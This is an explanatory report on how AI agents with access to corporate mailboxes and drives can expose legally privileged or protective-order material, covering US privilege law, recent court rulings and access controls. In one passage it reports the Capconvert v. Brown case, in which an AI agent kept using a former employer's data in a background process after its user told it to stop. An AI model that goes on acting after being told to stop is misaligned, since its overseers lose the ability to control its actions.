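# Keeping AI agents from reading and spreading legally privileged documents

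## Privilege, and how an AI agent comes to read protected documents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, carries out tasks by searching, opening files and sending messages. Organizations connect agents to their mailboxes, shared drives and search indexes so that staff can ask questions about the organization's records. These records include confidential advice from lawyers and material prepared for lawsuits. United States law lets an organization withhold this material from courts, regulators and opponents, but the organization can lose that right by letting the wrong people see it. This report explains the law before the engineering because the law determines which documents matter and which mistakes are serious.

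### What the law protects, and who can give it up

Attorney-client privilege is a client's right to keep confidential communications with a lawyer from being disclosed, if they were made to get legal advice. It exists because lawyers can advise well only when they know the full story, and clients tell the full story only in confidence. The leading case for companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976 accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's lawyers wrote a questionnaire that was sent to managers abroad under the chairman's signature, and the managers returned their answers to the general counsel. The Internal Revenue Service demanded the answers, but the Court held that they were privileged, even those from managers who had no part in directing what the company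 did with the advice.

That ruling makes privileged documents hard to spot. The chairman signed the letter and ordinary managers wrote the replies, so a search for lawyers' names in the "from" line would have missed much of the privileged material. The Court also held that privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts, so the tax agents could question the same managers, and had already interviewed about 25 people. A payments ledger does not become privileged because someone emails it to counsel, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig also explains in *Think Before You Chat*, a note to clients. An agent may therefore read the ledger but should not read the email asking counsel what it means.

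Privilege rules differ in other countries. In English courts, "the client" includes only employees whom the company has authorized to seek and receive legal advice, according to Mondaq's *The application of legal advice privilege to intra client documents*. Answers like those of Upjohn's managers might well fall outside legal advice privilege there. What follows is about United States law.

Work-product protection covers material prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial. The material need not record a conversation between lawyer and client, and its author need not be a lawyer, since the federal rule extends to a party's own consultants and insurers. The Upjohn general counsel's interview notes are an example, because they recorded which questions he thought were important and how the answers bore on his inquiry. Under *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019* (2019), a ruling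 by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on a raid on a law firm, an opponent may obtain factual work product by showing substantial need and no other way to get the equivalent without undue hardship. The lawyer's own thoughts have almost complete immunity.

The privilege holder is the client, who alone can waive the privilege. The lawyer has a duty to assert it on the client's behalf. When the client is a company, current management decides whether to waive. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court let the bankruptcy trustee of a failed commodity broker waive the privilege for conversations from before the bankruptcy, against the wishes of the broker's remaining director. A purchasing manager therefore has no authority to release counsel's advice, and neither does software running under the manager's account. Lawyer and client both hold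 work-product protection, so the client's consent alone may not be enough to waive it.

Waiver is the loss of protection, usually through disclosure to an outsider, and it can happen without a leak or bad faith. Bitdeer, a technology company, passed its law firm's advice to its own financial adviser, and in March 2025 a federal judge in New York concluded that this waived the privilege unless some other argument saved it. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the problem was that Bitdeer shared the advice to help the adviser handle a transaction, not to help its lawyers advise the company. The clothing company Universal Standard lost privilege over emails about its dispute with Target because it included its public relations firm on them, according to Managing IP's *US: When is attorney-client privilege waived?*. But in *Federal Trade Commission v. GlaxoSmithKline* (2002), the D.C. Circuit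 let a drug maker keep its privilege after it shared documents with public relations consultants, because they worked as members of the team handling the company's legal strategy. Whether sharing waives privilege therefore depends on the outsider's role, which an email's address line rarely shows.

The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* warns that waiving privilege in one document may waive it for everything on the same subject. Congress limited this risk in Federal Rule of Evidence 502, which it enacted in *Public Law 110–322* (2008). Under that rule, the waiver extends to undisclosed documents only if it was intentional, they concern the same subject as the disclosed one, and fairness requires considering them together. An inadvertent disclosure does not waive privilege if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and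 acted promptly to correct it. Both provisions apply only to disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency. If an agent emails counsel's advice to a supplier, neither applies, and the company has to rely on older, less predictable case law.

An agent may also come across protected documents that belong to someone else. Companies that face the same lawsuit often pool their lawyers' documents under a joint-defense agreement, and one member generally cannot waive the privilege for the rest, though its carelessness can expose them all. At a law firm, each client holds its own privilege. In the Fourth Circuit's case, federal agents copied a Baltimore defense lawyer's whole mailbox, about 52,000 emails. The firm searched them for the surname of the client under investigation and found 116 that matched. Many of the others concerned unrelated clients, some of whom the same prosecutors'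 office was investigating. An AI agent running under that lawyer's account could have read the same mailbox.

In litigation, an agent may also read an opponent's documents covered by a protective order, a court order that limits how the parties may use each other's confidential documents. These are often trade secrets or price lists with no lawyer involved, so they look like any other business file. In 2026 a magistrate judge in Colorado amended the protective order in *Morgan v. V2X* to restrict the parties from putting confidential material into AI tools whose contracts lack certain bans on training and disclosure.

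### What an agent is made of

An agent's language model only produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions and determines what the agent can read and keep. This software logs in with credentials, often those of the user's own account, and gives the model tools for searching, opening files and perhaps sending mail. Whatever the tools return goes into the context window, the text the model can work from at one time, along with the user's request and the standing instructions. Many agents also have a memory, where they save notes for later sessions, and nearly all keep logs of requests, retrieved passages and answers.

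An agent ingests a document when the document's content enters its context, search index, memory or logs. An agent's reach is the larger set of documents that its credentials and tools would let it open, whether or not it ever does.

People are often surprised by how much an AI agent can read. Microsoft's assistant Copilot draws on the emails, documents, chats and meeting transcripts that its user has permission to open. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) observes that many organizations had been relying on "security by obscurity". Staff had permission to open sensitive files but never did, because nobody knew where they were. A tool that searches everything the user can open can find those files. Microsoft describes oversharing as a risk that can be "amplified by Copilot and agent use".

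Most organizations use a model hosted by a vendor, so everything in the context window also goes to the vendor's servers. The New York City Bar Association distinguishes between two risks that people often confuse, that the model will retain the text and that the vendor will. Answering a question does not alter the model, so the text does not stay there for other customers to extract. But the vendor does handle the text and may store it. Anthropic's standard retention period for business API customers was seven days as of September 2025, unless the customer had arranged for no retention.

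### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a purchasing manager at a manufacturer asks her agent to "summarize where we stand with supplier X". The company is in a dispute with the supplier over late deliveries. In-house counsel wrote a memo about the dispute, and a colleague saved it in a project folder that the whole purchasing department can open. The manager has never seen the memo.

The software puts her request into the context window. The model responds with a search query, something like "supplier X delivery dispute contract", and the software runs it under her account across mail and shared drives. The search returns twenty results, each with a title and a short passage of text. Counsel's memo ranks near the top because it is the only document that summarizes the whole dispute. In the passage shown with it, counsel explains that the company's claim is weak because the company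 missed a notice deadline. Protected content is now in the context window, on the vendor's servers and probably in a log, even though the model has not opened any files.

Next the model picks the five most useful results and opens them, including the memo. It then writes a summary with two paragraphs on orders and invoices, one on the delays, and a sentence saying that the company's claim is weak and that a settlement around $400,000 would be sensible. That sentence isn't marked as legal advice, and it stays in the chat history. If the agent has a memory, a note such as "company would settle with supplier X for $400,000" may turn up in an unrelated session next year. The manager, who thinks the summary contains only business information, pastes it into an email to her contact at the supplier.

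Every permission check in this case worked. An instruction to ignore legal documents would also have taken effect too late, because the model has to read a passage before it can recognize it as legal. In other cases, the checks themselves fail. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that in January 2026 Microsoft identified a bug that let Copilot Chat process emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their "confidential" labels. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. LawFuel's *Microsoft's Copilot AI Read Your Confidential Emails* adds that Microsoft declined to say how many organizations the bug had affected.

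### Four events that people confuse

"The agent read something privileged" can describe four quite different situations, and the legal cost varies a great deal between them.

An agent may show a document's content to a colleague who has no need to know it, such as the purchasing manager reading the summary, if her work gave her no reason to know counsel's view. Courts say that a company keeps its privilege only if it confines a document to people who need to know what is in it. The D.C. Circuit applied this test leniently to GlaxoSmithKline, which had to show that it limited the documents to specific people whose duties related to them, but did not have to justify each name. The court contrasted an earlier case in which an agency lost confidentiality after admitting that it did not know who had had access. A company is close to that agency's position if it does not know which documents its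 AI agent can reach and keeps no log of what the agent retrieves. In practice the risk looks small. Only a few courts seem to have taken a corporation's privilege away on this ground, according to McGuireWoods' *Two Courts Address the Two Greatest Risks to Internal Corporate Communications' Privilege*. The same firm's *Court Backs Off Strict "Need-To-Know" Standard* (2026) calls the risk "almost never worth serious concern" after a December 2025 ruling in Arizona. Such access can still be serious at a law firm, because showing one client's file to a lawyer who acts against that client may breach the firm's duties even if the privilege survives.

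An agent that runs on a rented model sends content to the vendor with every request, so this disclosure is a condition of using the agent. The agent's tools can also send content to a vendor. Microsoft warns that connectors to outside AI products open new paths for data to leave an organization's environment. Whether this endangers attorney-client privilege is unsettled, and judges have so far disagreed about consumer chatbots. The company's best argument is that lawyers have long stored client files with cloud providers, which ethics authorities have approved as long as the lawyers took reasonable precautions. The New York City Bar Association makes this argument but concedes that the comparison is weak in one respect, because a cloud drive only holds a document while an AI system is meant to engage with what the document says. Work-product protection is more secure, because ordinarily only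 disclosure to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one, waives it. Even if privilege survives, a protective order, a joint-defense agreement or a client's own terms may forbid sending the material to the vendor at all.

The privilege is in real danger when an adversary or any other outsider receives the content, even a friendly outsider like Bitdeer's adviser, but work-product protection usually survives disclosure to a friendly outsider. The manager's email to supplier X puts both protections at risk because the supplier is the likely opponent in any lawsuit. A court might later excuse the slip, but the supplier would still know that the company thinks its claim is weak and would settle for about $400,000. The Fourth Circuit treated an adversary's review of privileged files as irreparable harm because nobody can undo the reading.

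Opposing counsel may mistakenly include a privileged memo in a batch of files, and your agent may summarize it overnight. The privilege at stake is the opponent's, and whether it survives depends largely on how careful the opponent was. Once the opponent gives notice of its claim in a federal civil case, the rules require you to return, sequester or destroy the memo and all copies, and to stop using it until a court resolves the claim. Besides the files in a folder, an agent's copies may include an index entry, a memory note and every summary that drew on the memo.

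### A running example

The size of these risks depends on numbers that few organizations have published, so this example uses assumed, round figures for easy arithmetic. Suppose a company's agent can reach 1,000,000 documents, of which 20,000, or 2%, are privileged. A law firm's share would be far higher, and a warehouse operator's might be lower.

If 2% of the documents are privileged and an agent opens 30 at random for one request, the chance that it opens at least one privileged document is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. At 200 requests a day, it would open 6,000 documents, about 120 of them privileged. Real searches are not random, however. A question about the canteen will almost never touch a legal file, while a question about a supplier in dispute very likely will, so the privileged documents the agent opens will be concentrated in matters where the company has an opponent. A screen with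 95% recall, meaning that it catches 95% of the privileged documents, would still leave 1,000 of the 20,000 within the agent's reach.

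## What courts have said when AI tools read protected material

When the purchasing manager's agent found counsel's memo, it sent a passage to the vendor that runs the language model. Neither the manager nor anyone outside the company had read the passage. If sending it counts as disclosing the memo, an agent can endanger privilege or breach a court order just by running a search. Otherwise, the harm begins only when the content reaches a person who should not have it.

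How courts treat AI tools that read protected material depends on which protection applies. Attorney-client privilege requires the holder to keep a communication confidential, so a court asks whether the AI vendor is an outsider. Work-product protection usually survives disclosure unless the material reaches an adversary or becomes likely to reach one. A protective order's wording determines what it forbids, and a party can breach the order without anyone losing privilege.

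Most of the cases so far concern people who chose to use an AI tool to work on a lawsuit, often without a lawyer. None involves an agent that came across a privileged file while doing another task, so applying them to the purchasing manager takes some guesswork.

### Giving an agent access to a folder

The case closest to a workplace agent is *Airbnb v. Tillman*, which Jennifer Wieland, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas, decided on December 2, 2026. Airbnb had sued Alan Tillman over trademarks, and he represented himself. Their protective order started from a standard form. The federal district court's *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders for the District of Kansas* offers an optional paragraph on AI. Under it, a party that submits confidential information to an AI tool must ensure that it can delete the information when the case ends, that no unauthorized person can see it, and that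 the tool runs in a secure environment. Airbnb and Tillman agreed to a stricter rule. As Robinson (2026) recounts in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, a party that "intends to submit" confidential material to an AI tool had to "first certify in writing" each of those safeguards to the other side.

Airbnb then handed over marketing data, settlement agreements, an expert's report and other confidential files. In April it emailed Tillman to remind him of the steps he had to take before "uploading" the files to any AI tool, and he promised to comply. He sent no certificate before using his AI tools. At his deposition in July he said that ChatGPT had helped him draft nearly every document in the case, but that "nothing has been uploaded" because Airbnb's files were on his own hard drive. When Airbnb's lawyers pressed him, he conceded that AI had examined the expert's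 report.

In August, Tillman explained that he kept the case files in a folder on his D: drive and let Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, open that folder when it worked on the case. He ran Codex through a business-level ChatGPT account. As with most agents, the model behind Codex normally runs on the vendor's servers, so the files stayed on his drive but the text of any file Codex read was sent to those servers.

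In September, Wieland told Tillman that she could not believe, "under any read of the English language", that giving Codex access to all of Airbnb's confidential documents was not submitting them. Tillman asked her to rewrite the clause so that a program's "intentional selection, retrieval, indexing, or review" of a file would count as submission. She found the change unnecessary and said that his use of Codex would still count as submission under his own definition, because the program had intentionally reviewed Airbnb's documents.

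Under the September remark, a party submits a document as soon as the agent can access it, but under Tillman's definition, only when the agent selects, indexes or reads it. Tillman lost under both rules, so later courts could adopt the narrower one. Wieland's remedy fits the broader rule, though. She ordered Tillman to move the files where his AI tools could not access them, so telling Codex to leave them alone would not have been enough.

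She also barred him permanently from using any AI program on Airbnb's confidential material and awarded Airbnb its reasonable expenses for the sanctions motion. She refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case and did not strike the filings he had written with it. His deadlines run from December 9 to December 31. Either side can still object to the district judge, and a magistrate judge's order does not bind other courts.

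Tillman could delete his own folder and the outputs on his machine, but he admitted that he "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". Most companies can't do so either. A lawyer who certifies deletion for a company is therefore also vouching for its vendor, and needs a deletion promise in the vendor's contract to rely on.

The closest case to an agent ignoring its instructions is *Capconvert v. Brown*, which a federal magistrate judge in California decided in July 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) describes how a marketing agency sued a former employee, Benjamin Brown, and obtained an order barring him from using its information or any AI agents built with it. Brown told his agent to stop working and to disable its scheduled jobs, but it kept using the agency's data in what he called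 a background process. The judge held that his distinction between the agent's conduct and his own "rings hollow". The order expressly covered AI agents, so the case does not establish a general rule, but a company that blames its agent for a breach is unlikely to get much sympathy from a court.

### Privilege and a consumer chatbot

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered about 31 documents that a defendant had prepared with Anthropic's Claude. Prosecutors had accused the defendant, an executive named Bradley Heppner, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, knowing he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defenses. Some of what he typed in came from his lawyers, and he later gave them the results,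 but they had not asked him to do this. The FBI seized the documents when it arrested him.

Rakoff gave three reasons for denying the privilege. First, Claude is not a lawyer, so Heppner had not been communicating with one. Second, the exchanges were not confidential, partly because Heppner had shared them with a third party and partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' text and disclose it to others, including regulators. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice, though Rakoff thought this was a closer call. Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, so the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any.

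Only the point about confidentiality matters when an agent opens counsel's memo. The memo was already a communication between lawyer and client, made to give legal advice, so the question is whether the company waived privilege. Rakoff addressed waiver in a footnote, because Heppner's lawyers had raised it only in passing. He wrote that even if some of the information was privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by typing it into Claude, "just as if he had shared it with any other third party", and he cited the privacy policy as a further reason.

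Lawyers disagree about what this means for business accounts. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* argues that using an enterprise service would not count as disclosure to a third party under Rakoff's reasoning. Rakoff's main discussion of confidentiality gives this some support, since it relies heavily on the consumer privacy policy. But the quoted words in the footnote don't depend on any policy, so they would apply even to a vendor with perfect contract terms. Clark Hill's *Pause Before You Prompt* warns that the disclosure terms that counted against Heppner may also appear in enterprise agreements. A company should check its own contract for those terms before relying on the word "enterprise".

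Rakoff also wrote that if counsel had told Heppner to use Claude, the tool might arguably have worked like a professional who acts as the lawyer's agent. He was alluding to *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 ruling that extended privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs. This reasoning could help a legal department that uses AI to analyze its own files. It would do little for the purchasing manager, because no lawyer directed her agent and its job was to summarize a supplier relationship.

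### Work product is safer

Rakoff first announced his decision from the bench on February 10, 2026. On the same day, Anthony Patti, a magistrate judge in Michigan, reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, refusing to let the defendants see what a self-represented plaintiff had done with AI tools. According to Paul Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, he reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons", and that if uploading text waived protection, hardly any modern way of drafting a document would be safe. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that Patti did not rule on attorney-client privilege.

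In March the Colorado judge in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), Maritza Dominguez Braswell, followed him. Archie Morgan, who had no lawyer, was suing V2X, his former employer, for discrimination, and the company wanted to know which AI tool he was using. She held that the federal civil rule protects material that a party prepares for a lawsuit, with or without a lawyer. Using a chatbot discloses the text to its vendor, but an adversary is highly unlikely to get it from the vendor without a court's help. She compared AI tools to Gmail, whose users also send their messages through another company's computers, and wrote that "routing information through a third-party system does not forfeit all privacy". Morgan still had to name his tool, because V2X needed to find out whether its confidential information had been compromised.

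*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes two state court rulings from June 2026 that protected ChatGPT records. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, the Texas Business Court protected ChatGPT conversations in a commercial dispute. The party in that case had lawyers, so it is a closer match for most companies. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York court quashed a subpoena that demanded a man's entire ChatGPT account from OpenAI, and compared using ChatGPT to using cloud storage.

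ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* advises lawyers not to rely on *Tate* outside Texas, because the Texas rule protects material prepared by a "party" and most rules do not. That seems overcautious for federal civil cases, since the federal rule that Dominguez Braswell applied also covers what a party prepares. Rakoff did not hold in *Heppner* that sharing material with AI waives work-product protection, though Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) presents the case that way. He denied the protection because Heppner's documents were not prepared by or for his lawyers and did not reflect their strategy. His footnote on waiver concerned privileged information.

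So the judges disagree about who can create work product, but much less about whether using a chatbot destroys the protection. If counsel wrote the memo on supplier X because a lawsuit looked likely, it is work product even on Rakoff's view, and it probably stays protected after the vendor handles it. The memo's attorney-client privilege is less secure.

In *Tate*, the court ordered Tate Group to identify every produced document it had put into ChatGPT by Bates number, the serial number that lawyers stamp on each page they hand over. A person who pasted a dozen files into a chatbot can probably reconstruct that list, but if an agent searched a folder on its own, the list can come only from a log of what it retrieved.

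### A blunter view from an English tribunal

There is less English authority. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), which concerned legal representatives who had cited cases invented by AI, Upper Tribunal immigration judges also said that uploading confidential documents to "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them in the public domain and waives privilege. They said that "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot could summarize documents without these risks. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, no English court or tribunal had commented directly on the point before.

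The tribunal's remarks describe the technology poorly. Casey and Raven (2026), in *A wAIver of privilege*, note that the judges misused "open source", which normally refers to software whose code anyone can read. Typing something into ChatGPT also doesn't publish it on the internet, but official guidance to English judges takes the same view as the tribunal. Carter Camerons' *The court gave privilege and the court has taken privilege away* quotes the October 2025 guidance, which tells judges to treat anything they enter into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". The tribunal's remarks give some reassurance to companies that run Copilot, but Casey and Raven still describe the position of enterprise tools as untested.

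### What protective orders now require

A court that is unsure whether a vendor is an outsider can avoid the question by stating in a protective order what the parties may do. The absence of an AI clause does not by itself permit AI use. Dominguez Braswell noted that the original order in *Morgan* already banned disclosure in any fashion, so sending documents to a provider that stores them might have breached it. The clauses that judges have added vary a good deal, and each would place different limits on an agent with access to the case folder.

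The simplest approach is a total ban. In *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council*, in July 2025, a federal court in Minnesota forbade the parties to "upload or otherwise disclose" confidential data to any generative AI platform. Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* calls this the bluntest of the options. Under such an order, the agent must not be able to open the files anywhere, regardless of the vendor's contract. For example, many orders allow a lawyer to email the opponent's price list to the purchasing manager for her comments. Her agent could then read it in her mailbox, even if the company has locked the case folder.

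In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas adopted a closed-tools rule, which permits AI tools but not public ones. People living near a chemical plant had brought the case, *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*. An existing order required a party to notify the others before using an AI tool on confidential information, and to keep that information from being used to train any tool not used exclusively in the case. The defendants wanted the same restrictions for everything produced in discovery, when parties exchange documents. Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell agreed, because if a public tool trains on a document that later turns out to be privileged, nobody can realistically get it back. The defendants offered no expert affidavit for this, but the plaintiffs never answered the point. The concern is fair for vendors that train on customers' text but weaker for those that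 only store it, since they can delete it.

A company agent with suitable terms could work on the *Jeffries* documents once the other parties had received notice and a chance to object. But the rule covers every produced document, including those that nobody marked confidential, so a filter that looks for the word "CONFIDENTIAL" would let any agent searching the drive read the unmarked ones.

Under the amended order in *Morgan*, the vendor's contract must forbid the provider to store or use inputs to train or improve its model, or to disclose them to anyone else unless that is essential to delivering the service. The contract must also let the party have the information deleted on request, and the party must keep written proof of these terms. Morgan had proposed allowing any tool in a "secure, closed-circuit environment", but Dominguez Braswell thought this dealt mostly with intruders and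 too little with what the provider itself might do. She acknowledged that her version would exclude most free and cheap tools, which hurts people without lawyers.

An enterprise agent might well meet the *Morgan* conditions, but the company using it would have to check more than the model's vendor. If a provider needs to pass confidential text to another company to deliver the service, the recipient must accept obligations at least as strict as those in the order. An agent may also connect to a search service, a transcription tool or a second model, and the company using the agent would need to check each of them in the same way.

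Kilpatrick's *Protective Orders in the Age of Generative AI* quotes a clause from two criminal cases in Washington State. It bars the parties from loading protected material into any AI tool, "generative or not", if someone who has not agreed to be covered by the order keeps rights to the data. The words "or not" extend the clause beyond chatbots, so it could cover a search engine that uses machine learning to rank a company's files, even before an agent queries it.

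The certification clause in *Airbnb* requires a party to certify before it submits anything. If access counts as submission, a company can breach the order without installing anything new. For example, its agent may have had access to the shared drive for a year when a paralegal saves the opponent's documents there, which lets the agent reach them before anyone has certified.

Some duties come from parts of an order that do not mention AI. The Kansas form defines "copies" to include extracts, summaries and descriptions that contain confidential information, and it requires the receiving party to return or destroy them when the case ends. An agent's chat summaries and memory notes fit that definition. Judges may also set AI rules in standing orders, which someone reading only the protective order would miss. eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected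 by Court* (2026) reports that in *Litton v. Roblox* a California magistrate judge refused to add AI wording to a protective order because his standing order already covered AI tools.

### Is the company's own agent an outsider?

None of these rulings decides the question that matters most to an organization with an agent in its mailboxes. If the vendor has agreed not to train on the organization's text, to keep it confidential and to delete it, does letting the agent read counsel's memo count as showing the memo to an outsider, or as using the organization's own equipment?

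Much of the recent reasoning favors the company. If ChatGPT is a tool and not a person, as Patti held, nobody receives a disclosure. The New York court's comparison with cloud storage supports the same conclusion, and both judges were considering consumer accounts, which have weaker terms than a business would normally negotiate. Microsoft and Google already store companies' emails with counsel, and their software scans those emails for viruses and indexes them for search. If automated processing by a vendor waived privilege, it is hard to see how ordinary email could still be privileged. *Capconvert* also helps a little, because it would be odd for courts to treat an agent as the company when it breaches an order but as a stranger when it reads a memo.

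But even if the agent is the company's instrument, the vendor is a separate business that holds a copy of the text, possibly for longer than the company knows, as Tillman's admission suggests. In his footnote, Rakoff treats the vendor like any other third party. He also adopted the view that privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", which nobody has with software. Existing exceptions for helpers do not fit well either. The Kansas form lets parties show confidential documents to document-processing firms, but only to those engaged "specifically in connection with this litigation", and a company-wide assistant is not.

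The main question is whether the vendor is a host or a recipient. If it is a host, like an email provider, it doesn't matter why the agent opened the memo. If it is a recipient, the purpose matters a great deal, because a company can usually share privileged advice without losing the privilege only with outsiders who help its lawyers advise it. The judge thought that sharing advice with Bitdeer's financial adviser had waived the privilege, even though the adviser was friendly and had a legitimate job to do. A purchasing agent is in much the same position as that adviser.

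The host view seems more likely to prevail where the contract is strict, mainly because rejecting it would put privilege in doubt for much ordinary cloud computing. A company that relies on this view still risks losing privilege, because no court has accepted the argument for this kind of agent. If the company loses, Federal Rule of Evidence 502 probably won't limit the damage, since its protections extend only to federal proceedings and agencies.

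A company can avoid the argument about vendors by running a model on its own computers, since no text then leaves its control. That answers the privilege question but may not satisfy a protective order. The clause in *Airbnb* applied to any AI tool, so a company would have had to certify even a model it ran itself before using it on the files.

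## Limiting which documents the agent can open

Limiting access is the first practical step because an agent cannot send its vendor a document it cannot open. This holds whether or not courts treat the vendor as an outsider. Closing the legal department's folders to the agent also avoids having to judge whether each document is privileged, a task at which every person and program makes mistakes. The judge in *Airbnb v. Tillman* used the same remedy when she ordered Tillman to move his opponent's files out of his AI tools' reach.

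Under the security principle of "least privilege", an account should have only the access its work requires. "Privilege" here means access rights, not legal privilege. CISA (2026), the U.S. cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents with partners in four other countries. The agencies use the word in the same sense when they warn of "privilege escalation", in which an account gains more access than anyone meant to give it.

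Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software, because a payroll program reads the same tables every month, but a purchasing manager may ask her agent almost anything. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the U.S. standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

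### Where privileged documents collect

A company can block an agent from a location only if it knows that privileged material is there. Most of the places in this table are easy to name, but a location-based rule works for only about half of them.

| Location | What it usually holds | Does a rule about the location work? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' mailboxes | Requests for advice and the replies | Yes, if it closes the whole mailbox |
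| Matter folders (one per lawsuit or deal) | Memos, draft court papers, opponents' documents | Yes |
| Legal-hold copies | Duplicates of staff emails and files that the company must preserve for a lawsuit | Yes, if they sit in a separate system |
| Backups and exports | Copies of everything else in this table | Yes, and few agents need them |
| Chat | Quick questions to counsel | Only for the legal department's own channels |
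| Meeting transcripts | Whatever counsel said on the call | Only for meetings that the legal department organizes |
| Drafts | Unsent questions to counsel, half-finished replies to a claim | Rarely, because they sit among the author's own files |
| Business inboxes | Emails that counsel wrote, received or was copied on | No |

Meeting transcripts are a fairly new source of privileged material. If in-house counsel joins a project call for ten minutes to explain the risk of a lawsuit, the recording software transcribes the advice and saves it with the rest of the meeting, often where every participant can open it.

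Folder rules don't protect privileged email in business inboxes, because they depend on someone having put the legal files in one place. When counsel emails the purchasing manager and four colleagues, the advice is in five inboxes, and each reply usually includes the earlier messages below it. If one of the five forwards the thread to a planner, the advice is in the planner's inbox too, with counsel's name several screens down. Blocking the agent from all inboxes would solve the problem, but it would leave most office agents with little to do.

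Restricting the agent by email address works better than restricting it by folder. The company can keep the agent from opening any email that a lawyer sent or received, which takes little work and catches many privileged emails. This rule also blocks many emails that are not privileged, since copying a lawyer on a message does not make it a request for advice. It misses forwarded threads if the software checks only the newest message, and it misses documents like the answers that Upjohn's managers wrote to a questionnaire from the chairman.

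Software can recognize that outside counsel's emails come from outside the organization. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview setting, off by default, that stops Copilot from drawing on external or untrusted emails. If a purchasing department switched it on for all external mail, Copilot couldn't use suppliers' emails either, so the setting suits departments that mostly work with colleagues.

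### A list of permitted sources or a list of forbidden ones

A company can list the sources an agent may open and block the rest, or list the sources it may not open and allow the rest. The most important difference is what happens when someone forgets to update the list. Suppose counsel sets up a folder for a new lawsuit without telling the IT department. A permitted list keeps the agent out of the folder, while a forbidden list lets it in until someone adds the folder. That delay matters because people write some of their frankest emails and memos in the first weeks of a dispute.

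The case for a forbidden list is that the agent stays useful. Staff ask about things that nobody foresaw, and an agent with a short list of sources will often find nothing, or will answer from an incomplete set of files without any sign that something is missing. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns administrators that even hiding too many sites makes Copilot's answers inaccurate or incomplete. (SharePoint is Microsoft's system for shared files, which it divides into sites.)

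Microsoft has offered both kinds of list and is retiring the list of permitted sites. According to Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*, the feature of that name limits organization-wide search and Copilot to sites the company chooses, but Copilot can still use files that the user owns or has opened before. Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) sets January 31, 2027, as the last day, with no extensions. Microsoft will not transfer the old settings, and it warns that restricted content may become discoverable afterwards. A company that uses the feature to keep Copilot out of its legal department's sites has until that date to restrict them another way.

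The replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, is a blocklist. When an administrator marks a site, its files stop appearing in organization-wide search and in Copilot. Anyone who had permission to open the files still has it, and Copilot in Word can still summarize a file that the user has open. The setting does not work on OneDrive, where staff keep their personal files and many of their drafts. Microsoft presents it as a way to gain time while a company corrects its permissions.

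Until this summer the setting also had an exception for files that the user had recently viewed, edited or shared. Office365ITPros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026), from a blog for Microsoft administrators, reports that Microsoft is removing it and expects little practical effect. The effect may be larger for privileged material, because the people who have recently opened counsel's memo are working on the dispute and are also the most likely to ask an agent about it.

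Restricted Access Control is stronger. Microsoft says it limits a site to a specific set of users and overrides the site's earlier permissions. If the purchasing manager is not on that list, an agent running under her account cannot open anything in the site either. This is the better choice for legal's own sites, because few people outside the department need them. Microsoft (2026) began enforcing the restriction across its search results only in late July, which implies that it had not always applied there.

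A permitted list works best for an agent with one job. A purchasing agent might need only the order system, the invoice archive, the supplier contracts and the department's project folders. That list would keep it out of every legal store, but the agent would still find counsel's memo on supplier X, which is in a project folder.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

Most AI office assistants act with the permissions of the person using them. The software exchanges the user's login for a temporary credential in the agent's name, and Microsoft says that the agent can then open only what the user is authorized to open and has consented to. This stops an agent from showing a junior employee the directors' files. It doesn't protect files that the employee has access to but shouldn't, which is how the purchasing manager's agent found the memo.

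The alternative is to give the agent its own identity, with its own permissions. The company can then leave the legal department's files out of those permissions, so the agent cannot open them even when the general counsel asks it to. A separate identity also lets the logs distinguish the agent's actions from those of staff, which Microsoft gives as one reason for agent identities. This makes it much easier for a company to list every document its AI tool read if it has to do so for a court, as Tate Group did.

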